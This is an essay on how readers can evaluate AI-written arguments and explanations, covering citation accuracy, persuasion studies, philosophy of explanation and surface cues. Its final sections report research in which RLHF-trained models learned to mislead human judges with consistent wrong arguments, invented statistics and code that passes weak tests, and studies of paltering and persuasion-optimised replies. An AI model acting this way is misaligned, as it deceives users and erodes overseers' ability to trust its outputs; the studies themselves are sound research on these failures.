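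A link can work and lead to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research reports that models wrote with web citations. For each of the eleven commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic, but the cited pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims, depending on the model. Support was worse when models searched more. GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 per cent when it could make two tool calls, such as searches, to 17 per cent when it could make 150, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58 per cent.

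These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers' software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge was another language model, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its verdicts. A claim also failed if the page didn't mention it, so many of the failed claims may be true. Even so, a reader who checks only that the linked page is on the right subject learns very little about the claim.

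### Premises that only experts can check

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He calls a statement in the experts' field esoteric if the novice can't tell from personal knowledge whether it is true, and calls all other statements exoteric. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, and the novice also has trouble judging how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. The novice therefore usually can't accept the conclusion based on the argument itself.

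Goldman thinks novices can still learn something from watching experts argue. If one expert answers every point her rival makes and the rival never answers hers, a novice who can't assess the answers still has some reason to think the first expert knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing the subject. Goldman also considers credentials, what other experts think, whether an expert has an interest in the outcome and, perhaps best of all, the expert's track record.

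One objection is that using these signs well also takes expertise. A novice who can't follow a debate may not notice when a reply misses the point. Language models make the problem worse because they can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection within seconds. And when a single model writes both sides of a debate, the winning side hasn't shown superior knowledge.

Agreement between experts can also mislead. Goldman explains why with Bayes' theorem. Let H be a hypothesis that expert X believes. X's belief is evidence for H to the extent that this ratio is greater than 1:

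> P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the reader multiplies that ratio by another:

> P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Suppose X would believe a claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. X's belief is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so a reader who started at 50 per cent confidence should move to 80 per cent on learning that X believes it. If Y is just as reliable and reached the same view independently, their agreement is 16 times as likely if the claim is true, and confidence rises to about 94 per cent. But if Y repeats whatever X believes, Y's agreement adds no evidence and confidence stays at 80 per cent. Independence matters in the same way when a reader checks one chatbot's claim about melatonin with a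 second chatbot. The two models may have learned from many of the same web pages, and their answers don't show how independent they are.

In 2014 the psychologists Marc Stadtler and Rainer Bromme proposed the content-source integration model, which describes how people deal with conflicting scientific claims. Suppose one website claims that nanoparticles in sunscreen can pass through the skin, and another denies it. The reader first has to notice the conflict and then make sense of it, perhaps by ignoring it, finding a way for both claims to be true, or attributing it to a difference between the sources, such as one scientist's job at a sunscreen company. To resolve the conflict, the reader can judge the claims directly or decide whom to believe. People without the relevant knowledge tend to do the latter.

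Kubsch argues that a chatbot leaves readers without a real source. A human expert has interests, a reputation to lose and a record of past claims, and a reader can often trace a claim back to whoever first made it. A chatbot's answer draws on more sources than it could list, and no one stakes a reputation on it. Citations help readers trace some of the claims, but readers have to check the citations too. According to Kubsch, readers respond by imagining a speaker, based on the answer's tone and their own ideas about science. Without assessing the claim itself, someone who thinks of science as technical and certain will imagine an expert they have no standing to question, while someone who distrusts science may reject the same answer because of how it sounds.

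Kubsch's argument is theoretical, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet tested its central part, about how readers behave when a chatbot is confidently wrong. He may also understate the evidence available to readers, because chatbots' makers have reputations and researchers can measure how often a model is right. But that evidence comes from outside the text and is about the model in general, not the claim about melatonin.

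### Texts packed with factual claims

Even a reader who could check any single premise may not have time to check them all. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. The researchers assigned the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. The most effective strategy, supplying facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

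The extra claims were often less accurate. The researchers had another language model rate the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62 per cent with the instruction to supply facts and 78 per cent with other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, a conversation contained about 22 claims, of which 30 per cent (six or seven) were inaccurate. On average, a conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent (about one) were inaccurate.

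The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making many claims, not what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The evidence that the number of claims itself changes minds is weaker, because the researchers varied the instructions and not the number directly. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), adds some support by showing that limiting how much the AI could write brought its persuasiveness down to the level of the human experts. People who only read a text may be affected less, since conversations in the 2025 study were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

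Spot checks work quite well on this sort of text. If 30 per cent of the claims are wrong and a reader checks five at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. But to find out whether the argument holds, the reader should reconstruct it and start with the claims that its conclusion depends on.

### What the author left out

An author can mislead readers without writing anything false. Suppose a chatbot reports that eight out of ten patients who took a drug recovered within a week. Even if this is true, the drug looks useless or worse if nine out of ten patients who took nothing did too. A careful reader can notice that this comparison is missing and ask for it. But if the chatbot describes two trials in which the drug worked and leaves out five in which it didn't, the reader can't tell from the text that any trials are missing.

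Experts are better at noticing omissions because they know what ought to be there. Goldman observes that novices usually don't know most of the facts that would undermine an expert's argument. He also cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profits but only 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. One possible reason is that companies leave unfavourable results unpublished. A reader of a single favourable paper can't tell whether that has happened.

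Fact-checking each sentence doesn't show whether an argument leaves out the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues rated claims one at a time, so a conversation could score 100 per cent for accuracy and still be one-sided. Their models argued for left-wing or right-wing positions, depending on their instructions. If a model can find ten true points in favour of a policy whether or not the policy is good, those points are weak evidence for it.

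Before reading on, a reader can list what a fair case would have to include, such as costs, a comparison group and the best evidence against the conclusion, then check which are missing. Asking the same chatbot to argue the opposite side is another easy way to find missing facts, though the new answer will also leave some out.

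## Telling whether an explanation explains

Every sentence in an explanation can be true without the text explaining anything. If a chatbot says a bridge collapsed because the load was more than it could bear, the reader still doesn't know what went wrong with this bridge. The same answer is true of almost every bridge collapse. Philosophers disagree about what an explanation has to add. Their main accounts all have well-known problems, but each suggests a useful question to ask about a text.

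### What the main accounts require

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Carl Hempel's account shaped most of the later debate. For Hempel, explaining an event means deducing it from premises that include at least one general law. Suppose a 10-metre flagpole stands on level ground and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the pole's shadow must be 10 metres long. A reader can apply this account by asking whether they could have worked out that the event would happen from the text and laws they already accept.

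But we can also work backwards from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun to deduce that the pole is 10 metres tall, even though the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height.

James Woodward's account avoids this problem by requiring an explanation to cite something that makes a difference to the outcome. Sawing the pole in half would halve the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip would not change the pole. So the reader can ask what would have to change to get a different result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) covers Woodward's and other causal accounts developed since about 1990.

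Philip Kitcher thinks that explanations unify our knowledge by letting us derive many different facts from a few patterns of reasoning. Newton's theory of gravity accounts for falling apples, tides and the orbits of planets in much the same way. On this view, we can judge an explanation by asking what else the same reasoning would explain. Kitcher also requires the patterns to be strict about what they apply to, in order to exclude explanations like "God willed it", which fits any fact at all.

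### Does it only restate the thing it explains?

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, examiners ask a medical student why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", and they applaud. "Dormitive" means sleep-inducing and a "virtue" here is a power, so he has only said that opium makes people sleep because it has the power to make people sleep. A reader can catch this kind of circularity by replacing each technical term with its definition.

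The student's answer has a little content, since it attributes the sleep to the opium and not, for example, to the patient's expectation of falling asleep. But the examiners had already assumed that when they asked the question.

A better answer is that opium contains morphine, which attaches to receptors on nerve cells and makes some of the cells that keep people awake less active. This answer contains information that wasn't in the question. It also helps explain why naloxone, a drug that blocks those receptors, can wake someone from an opioid overdose.

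### What would have happened otherwise?

Suppose someone says a cold cleared up because the patient took vitamin C for a week. Most colds clear up in a week or so anyway, so the vitamin probably made little difference, and the explanation fails.

Vitamin C explains why sailors with scurvy recovered when they ate citrus fruit. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tested six treatments on twelve sick sailors, two men to each. The two who ate oranges and lemons improved fastest, and the other ten showed roughly what would have happened without the fruit. Few texts include a comparison like this, but the reader can still ask whether the author gives any reason to think the outcome would have been different without the supposed cause.

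### Does it explain this outcome rather than its rivals?

Grimm says in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* that people ask why something happened because they sense that it could have gone in other ways. It often helps to name the alternative in the question.

One answer to why maple leaves turn red in autumn is that the trees stop making the green pigment chlorophyll when the days get shorter. This explains why the leaves turn red rather than staying green. But birches also stop making chlorophyll, and their leaves turn yellow. To explain why maples turn red rather than yellow, the answer also needs to include the fact that the yellow pigments were in the leaves all summer, hidden by the green, while many maples also make a red pigment in autumn.

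A quick version of this test is to imagine the opposite outcome and check whether the same text would explain it equally well. A chatbot that says a new tax failed because of "a complex interplay of economic and political factors" could have said the same if the tax had succeeded.

### Could its details change while it still accounted for the same fact?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that good explanations are "hard to vary", and uses the seasons as an example. In a Greek myth, Hades, the god of the underworld, abducts Persephone and makes her return to him every year. Her mother Demeter, the goddess of the harvest, is so sad each time that the world turns cold. A storyteller could change almost any detail, such as using another god or replacing the sadness with anger, and the story would account for winter just as well.

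The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and has longer days and stronger sunlight during that time. Wikipedia's *Explanatory power* repeats Deutsch's point that these details are hard to change without ruining the theory. For example, the tilt means Australia must have its summer during the European winter. If it didn't, astronomers would have no good way to adjust the theory. The Greeks didn't know about Australia's seasons, but they could easily have adapted their myth to fit them by having Demeter drive the warmth away to the south.

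A common objection is that preferring hard-to-vary explanations is just Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. In the LessWrong forum discussion *The worldview of David Deutsch*, a commenter argues that a hard-to-vary explanation is one with no redundant parts. The two principles are closely connected when scientists fit curves to data. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers, so it will usually miss a third point, but a curve with ten can pass through any ten points with different horizontal positions. Deutsch replies that "Demeter did it" is a very simple explanation and yet easy to vary. His critics can answer that it only looks simple because the words are short, and that a full description of a goddess who controls the weather would be very complicated. If simplicity is judged by the full description, the two principles are hard to tell apart.

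The same commenter finds the test rather subjective. How easily someone can vary an explanation depends on what they know, and a reader who has never studied astronomy may not see why changing the tilt would ruin the explanation. A defender of Deutsch can answer that the test works best for comparing two explanations of the same fact and for inviting other people to produce variants. Once someone writes a variant that works, everyone can see that the original was easy to vary.

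Some hard-to-vary explanations are false. In 1596 the astronomer Johannes Kepler explained why there should be exactly six planets. There are only five regular solids (the cube is one), and if they are nested between six spheres, the spheres have roughly the same relative sizes as the planets' orbits. Kepler could not have added a seventh planet to this explanation, because geometry doesn't allow a sixth regular solid, but there are more than six planets.

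Deutsch can accept this example because he doesn't claim that hard-to-vary explanations are always true. *Explanations as Hard to Vary Assertions* summarizes his view that no belief is beyond doubt and that we have to choose between candidate explanations by experiment and observation. The discovery of Uranus in 1781 refuted Kepler's theory because the theory had nothing that could be adjusted to accommodate it. According to Elton (2020), Deutsch also thinks that scientific theories can extrapolate far beyond the facts they were made for because they are hard to vary. This makes them easier to test, but they may still fail the tests.

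I think the most serious objection for a reader is that many true explanations are easy to vary.

A tenant's dropped cigarette could explain why a house burned down, but a candle or a faulty heater would explain it equally well. Only outside evidence, such as a cigarette end where the fire started, rules out the alternatives. If an explanation of a one-off event like this is easy to vary, that is a reason to look for such evidence, not to reject the explanation.

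### Measuring explanatory power

Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, propose a way to put a number on how well a hypothesis explains a fact. Explanatory power, in their sense, is how far a hypothesis makes the fact more expected than it would otherwise be. With h for the hypothesis and e for the fact, their measure is:

> E(e,h) = [P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] ÷ [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)]

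It runs from −1, when the hypothesis rules the fact out, to 1, when the hypothesis guarantees it.

Suppose a gardener finds a seedling dead in the morning and wonders whether frost killed it. The forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of frost, and such seedlings die on 90 per cent of frosty nights and 10 per cent of other nights. Overall, the seedling had a 50 per cent chance of dying. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of frost is 0.9 if the seedling died and 0.1 if it survived:

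> E = (0.9 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8

A neighbour suggests instead that garden spirits decided the seedling's fate. This fits death and survival equally well, so P(e | h) is 0.5. If the seedling was also 50 per cent likely to die without any spirits, its death has no bearing on whether they exist. Starting from a probability of 0.5, the calculation is:

> E = (0.5 − 0.5) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0

The score is zero because the spirits make no difference to the chance of death. A hypothesis that fits every outcome equally can still score above zero. If seedlings without spirits died only 10 per cent of the time, the same hypothesis would score 0.4, because it would make the death less surprising.

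Any hypothesis that guarantees the fact scores 1 on this measure, including the hypothesis that opium has the power to make everyone who takes it sleep. A curse that always kills seedlings would also score 1, higher than the frost, however unlikely the curse is. The measure doesn't account for causal direction either. A falling barometer gets a positive score because it makes a storm more expected, although it doesn't explain the storm. The measure is meant only for hypotheses that already count as explanations on other grounds, so a reader needs to apply the earlier tests first.

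The probabilities are also hard to estimate. To estimate how likely the fact would be if the hypothesis were false, a reader has to consider all the rival hypotheses, including those nobody has thought of. Without good data, the formula is mostly useful as a reminder to ask how surprising the fact would be if the explanation were false.

### Where readers go wrong

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people short descriptions of psychological findings with good or bad explanations. One finding was that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble setting aside their own point of view. The bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what other people know, which only restates the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans or brain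 regions, information that experts in the study confirmed was irrelevant to the logic.

The participants were 81 people without training, 22 students taking a neuroscience course and 48 experts. They rated how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to 3. These were the averages for the people without training:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
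| Bad explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The neuroscience hardly affected ratings of good explanations, but it made bad ones much more satisfying. It also swayed the students, but not the experts. The effect doesn't seem to depend on pictures of brains. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* reviews several experiments that found it without pictures, and one in which adding a picture to the neuroscience text made no further difference.

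The effect extends beyond neuroscience. According to *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found in 2016 that non-experts are too easily attracted to explanations that bring in a more basic science for no good reason, such as explanations in biology that mention chemistry.

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, studied technical vocabulary in nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One topic was why some hard candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was little more than the statement that crushing candy can produce light. Another version added jargon, stating that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. In the complete explanation, crushing the sugar produces static electricity, and the discharges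 release energy that the candy absorbs and re-emits as visible light.

Without jargon, circular explanations got an average satisfaction rating of about 2.8, compared with 4.4 for complete ones. Adding jargon raised the rating of circular explanations by about 0.7 points but had no effect on ratings of complete ones. People seem to assume that the jargon fills the gap they would otherwise notice. The jargon raised ratings even when the researchers made up the words, for example by replacing "hydrolysis" with "dryholysis".

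Cruz and Lombrozo point out that this reaction can be rational, because a reader who doesn't understand a term may reasonably expect that some expert does. But this is a reason to think that an explanation exists, and the reader still doesn't have it.

Readers also misjudge their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how the devices worked and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were consistently lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

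Mills and Keil (2004) note in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their understanding of explanations. One likely reason is that people can easily tell whether they know the capital of France, but an explanation has many layers, and knowing the top one can feel like knowing them all. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that scientists also overestimate how deeply they understand their own theories.

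A reader can also test a chatbot's explanation by closing it and trying to write it out, or by asking themselves a question that it should enable them to answer. Cruz and Lombrozo asked some participants to explain the phenomenon themselves after reading a circular explanation, and this cut the advantage of jargon by about half. Answering a follow-up question cut it by about 40 per cent. A drop in confidence doesn't always mean that the particular text has a gap, though. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding. Seeing which step is missing is more informative than the drop in confidence.

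### What a feeling of understanding is worth

The philosopher J. D. Trout argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. He traces the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that we could have predicted it. A reader who asks why a company failed already knows that it failed, so almost any account of earlier events will seem to lead to the bankruptcy. Trout holds that an explanation is good because of how it relates to the world, regardless of how anyone feels about it.

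In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen focuses more on what the feeling makes people do. Nobody can investigate everything, so people use the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought about a question enough. Anyone who can fake that feeling can make them stop thinking before they find the flaws. Nguyen suggests that manipulators do this by imitating what real understanding provides, such as the ability to make sense of new cases quickly. A conspiracy theory, for example, lets a believer explain almost any new event within seconds. This is also a problem for the question based on Kitcher's account, since a reader who asks what else the theory explains will get a long list.

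A language model can produce a manipulative explanation without anyone intending it. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that models may learn the cues people respond to, and so could add jargon.

There is still a case for giving the feeling some weight. Philosophers have often held that people have some initial justification for believing what seems clearly true to them. Nie (2024) describes this view in *The dark side of clarity*, then argues that such experiences can do harm in less favourable cases. The experiments also suggest that the feeling carries information. Weisberg's untrained participants rated good explanations about 1.6 points above bad ones when the text contained no neuroscience, and still about 0.7 points above them when it did.

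A reader's sense that an explanation is missing something may be more useful than a sense of satisfaction. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether a model's answers were correct. The more convincing they found the explanations, the worse they were at detecting wrong answers. When they found certain kinds of explanation unhelpful, they trusted the answers less, and most of those answers were wrong. But correct explanations of difficult subjects can also be unsatisfying, so dissatisfaction is a better reason to ask another question than to reject the explanation.

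### Explanations written by language models

Recent experiments mostly measure whether people like machine-written explanations or find them useful, not whether they explain. In the false-trust study, participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that a model had generated afterwards, independently of how the answer came about, and so weren't records of the process. Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out on the way to its answer, got the lowest ratings, with 56.5 per cent of responses calling them helpful. The traces may not be fully accurate records of the process either.

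In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at images meant to show how an AI system makes its decisions. Adding a model-written explanation raised their trust in the system and their ratings of how well they understood it. Given the illusion of explanatory depth, these ratings are weak evidence that they understood it better.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which people had to learn a strategy. Learners given explanations that machine judges rated highly did no better than those who worked out the strategy alone. Short explanations by experts, which focused on the main rule, helped learners who were already doing fairly well. These comparisons were exploratory and involved subgroups of participants, so they need repeating.

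*ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) asked people with different levels of education about answers to 40 "why" questions. An answer counted as informative if it introduced a concept new to the participant and connected it to something they already knew. GPT-4's answers did about 20 per cent worse than answers that the researchers, who weren't experts in the subjects, had collected from the web. For participants with graduate degrees in physics, GPT-4's graduate-level answers were informative for only 19 per cent of the questions. The model dates from June 2023, so newer ones may well do better. The study measured how well the answers suited their readers, so a false explanation could have scored highly.

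Joshi and colleagues include a simple explanation of why the sky is blue, which makes a good exercise whether a person or a machine wrote it. Slightly reworded, the explanation is that sunlight passes through the bubble of air around the Earth, where it sometimes hits little bits of air and gets scattered.

This answer goes beyond restating the question by introducing scattering. It also implies that without air, nothing would scatter the light and the daytime sky would be black, as it is on the Moon. But it doesn't explain why the sky is blue rather than white or green, because it contains nothing about colour and would fit a green sky equally well. On Schupbach and Sprenger's measure, it would score highly as an explanation of why the sky is bright and about zero as an explanation of why it is blue.

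The missing detail is that air scatters light in inverse proportion to the fourth power of its wavelength. Blue light has a wavelength of about 450 nanometres and red light about 650, so air scatters blue more strongly by a factor of (650 ÷ 450)⁴, or a little over four. This explanation is also much harder to vary, because reversing the sign of the exponent would imply a reddish sky.

Violet light has an even shorter wavelength than blue and scatters more, so the improved answer still doesn't explain why the sky is blue rather than violet. The reader also needs to know that sunlight contains less violet than blue and that human eyes are less sensitive to violet.

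## How polished writing misleads readers, and how accurate readers are

Readers usually form a quick impression of a text before deciding whether to reconstruct its argument or test its explanation. That impression depends partly on surface cues, features of the writing such as fluency, length, confidence or technical vocabulary. Readers take these cues as signs of quality, although they are not part of the reasoning.

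Judging an argument by how well it is written is often sensible. Human authors who write carefully also tend to think carefully, and confused thinking is hard to write up clearly. A teacher who finds three misspelt names on the first page of an essay can expect mistakes in the argument too, and will probably be right more often than not.

### The smell of a proof

Even mathematicians, who officially accept nothing without proof, use quick impressions. Klowden and Tao write that experienced mathematicians notice a "smell" about an argument, perhaps subconsciously, well before they have checked its steps, a metaphor borrowed from the "code smells" of software engineering. These impressions have been reasonably reliable because mathematicians with good intuition mostly write proofs that are largely correct, with fixable errors, while those without it tend to make enough superficial mistakes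 to put a reader on guard.

The first sign in the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2008 blog post "Ten signs a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong" is that the authors haven't used TeX, the typesetting software nearly all mathematicians use. Two others are that the method would also prove something much stronger and perhaps false, and that it conflicts with a known impossibility result the authors never mention. Chatbots produce TeX on request, so the first sign no longer filters out many wrong proofs. The other two concern the mathematics itself, so they count against a machine-written proof as much as against a human one.

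A proof smells good partly because it gives some insight into why the theorem is true. Following the mathematician William Thurston, Klowden and Tao say that readers want to know which parts of the argument are crucial, which are new and which are routine. This understanding also gives readers a reason to trust the proof. One misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, but if the strategy is clear and resembles methods that have worked before, someone can probably repair the error. Klowden and Tao think mathematicians already rely on smell too much, since papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages and referees don't always check them line by line.

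The smell of a machine-written proof can mislead readers, because a bad proof can look perfect and a correct one can seem wrong or pointless. Klowden and Tao warn that a model trained only to produce formally correct proofs could write "odorless" ones, which pass verification but teach the reader very little. They mention AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose solutions to 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems contained redundant or inexplicable steps, though a proof checker confirmed that the solutions were correct.

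Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work on formal verification, is less motivated to read a paper that a language model partly wrote. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) quotes his explanation that such a paper comes partly from "something who believed that what they are writing is plausible", whereas a human author believes that the paper is true. His worry doesn't depend on whether a language model can believe anything, which philosophers dispute. An honest author who can't justify a step will often hesitate, add a caveat or write an awkward paragraph, and a reader can use these signs to find the weak point. Buzzard expects a model's text to hide the gap instead.

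Kontorovich imagines a system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, of which 99 are correct. He says mathematicians judge the reliability of human papers by the quality of the exposition, the handling of special cases and whether the results seem plausible. He argues that they can't use these signals to pick out the one bad paper when all 100 come from the same source. This goes a little too far, because a paper that mishandles a special case still differs from one that doesn't. But readers have to understand the mathematics to see the difference, which is the work they hoped to avoid by relying on these signals.

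### What polish is worth when everything is polished

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a useful cue can become almost worthless. Call a text careful if its author, human or machine, has worked through the reasoning properly. Suppose that 80 per cent of careful human texts are polished, but only 20 per cent of careless ones. Polish then multiplies the odds that a text is careful by:

> P(polished | careful) ÷ P(polished | careless) = 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4

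If half of all human texts are careful, the odds that a given text is careful are 1 to 1. For a polished one, the odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

Now suppose a language model polishes nearly everything, so that 99 per cent of its careful texts and 95 per cent of its careless ones are polished. The multiplier is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, so a reader who gave a text a 50 per cent chance of being careful should raise that to only about 51 per cent on seeing that it is polished.

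A reader often doesn't know whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The last row of this table covers a pile with equal numbers of human and machine texts, half of each careful:

| | Careful texts that are polished | Careless texts that are polished | Multiplier | Chance that a polished text is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Machine texts | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
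| Mixed pile | 89.5% | 57.5% | 1.56 | 61% |

Machine-written text therefore makes polish a weaker signal for human authors too, as long as readers can't tell it from human writing. Polish also becomes a weaker signal when people ask a chatbot to tidy up their careless drafts, because this raises the 20 per cent.

On these numbers, clumsy writing still lowers the odds that a text was produced with care, by a factor of four for human texts and five for machine texts. But only 3 per cent of the machine texts are clumsy, so readers of machine texts could rarely use this evidence.

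The real percentages of careful and careless texts with good prose will vary between models and subjects, but the ratio between them determines how strongly good prose indicates care. If careless texts are nearly as likely to have it, good prose is weak evidence of care, however much readers enjoy it.

### Training a model on human approval

Polish could become misleading, not just uninformative, if the process that produces a text favours whatever readers approve of. Developers train many chatbots partly this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

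Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between three things: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how the reward model scores it. Training directly optimizes the score. They cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. A reward model that imitates such people will score such answers highly too. The chatbot can then improve its score by being right more often or by seeming right more often. If a question is too hard for it, seeming right may be the only option, and this can happen without anyone intending it.

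To test the idea, Wen and colleagues trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For each question, it chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model made for this task and once with a general one based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The other model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

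The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading tasks to judge the answers, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The readers could see the whole story but had only three minutes per question. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

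Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. People also made more mistakes:

| | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

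In the worst case, readers did worse than chance. Their effort hadn't dropped, since they used the full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs.

Before RLHF, the question-answering model's wrong arguments were often easy to recognize. The model might begin by defending answer A and end by defending answer B, or invent irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, its wrong arguments were more consistent, their causal fallacies were harder to spot, and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a reader wrote that they showed the answer was correct.

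The programs became harder to read, so the programmers had to rely on simple tests instead of following the logic. One faulty program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests. The earlier model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of them, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

### How well that result has held up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The software cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it rated 86 to 88 per cent of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story. So the model being trained usually couldn't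 find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, which left little to reward except persuasive writing.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but again removed most of the story, it learned very little, though the pattern didn't return. The original effect seems to depend on details of the set-up. The 2024 paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't had the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, and that the 2024 paper doesn't mention the restriction.

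Their criticism has limits too. They retrained the model in only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the experiment with human readers. For the programming task, they found that the software had cut off roughly 30 per cent of the problem descriptions, but didn't test how much this mattered. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

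The criticism affects what the experiment implies about ordinary training much more than it affects the findings about readers. Whatever caused the later model to write as it did, its neat, consistent arguments for wrong answers fooled readers who had the full story in front of them and three minutes to check. They approved its wrong answers much more often than the earlier model's.

Training strongly rewards a model for being right when the model can find the right answer and its judges can recognise it. Because of flaws in their training setup, Wen and colleagues accidentally studied a model that mostly couldn't find the right answer, with a judge that couldn't recognise it. Models and their judges may be in a similar position on open questions in philosophy or at the edge of a science, although nobody has shown that training has the same effect there.

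*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 per cent over the original model. Four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent in the paper's Marketplace test: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering" (using true statements to give a false impression).

Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. One model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. The selected replies also contained more factual claims, and accuracy tended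 to fall where persuasiveness rose, as it did with the instruction to supply facts.

The gain for commercial models was much smaller, about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for choosing among them with the reward model to help much. Having a model imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

### Length, confidence and the number of claims

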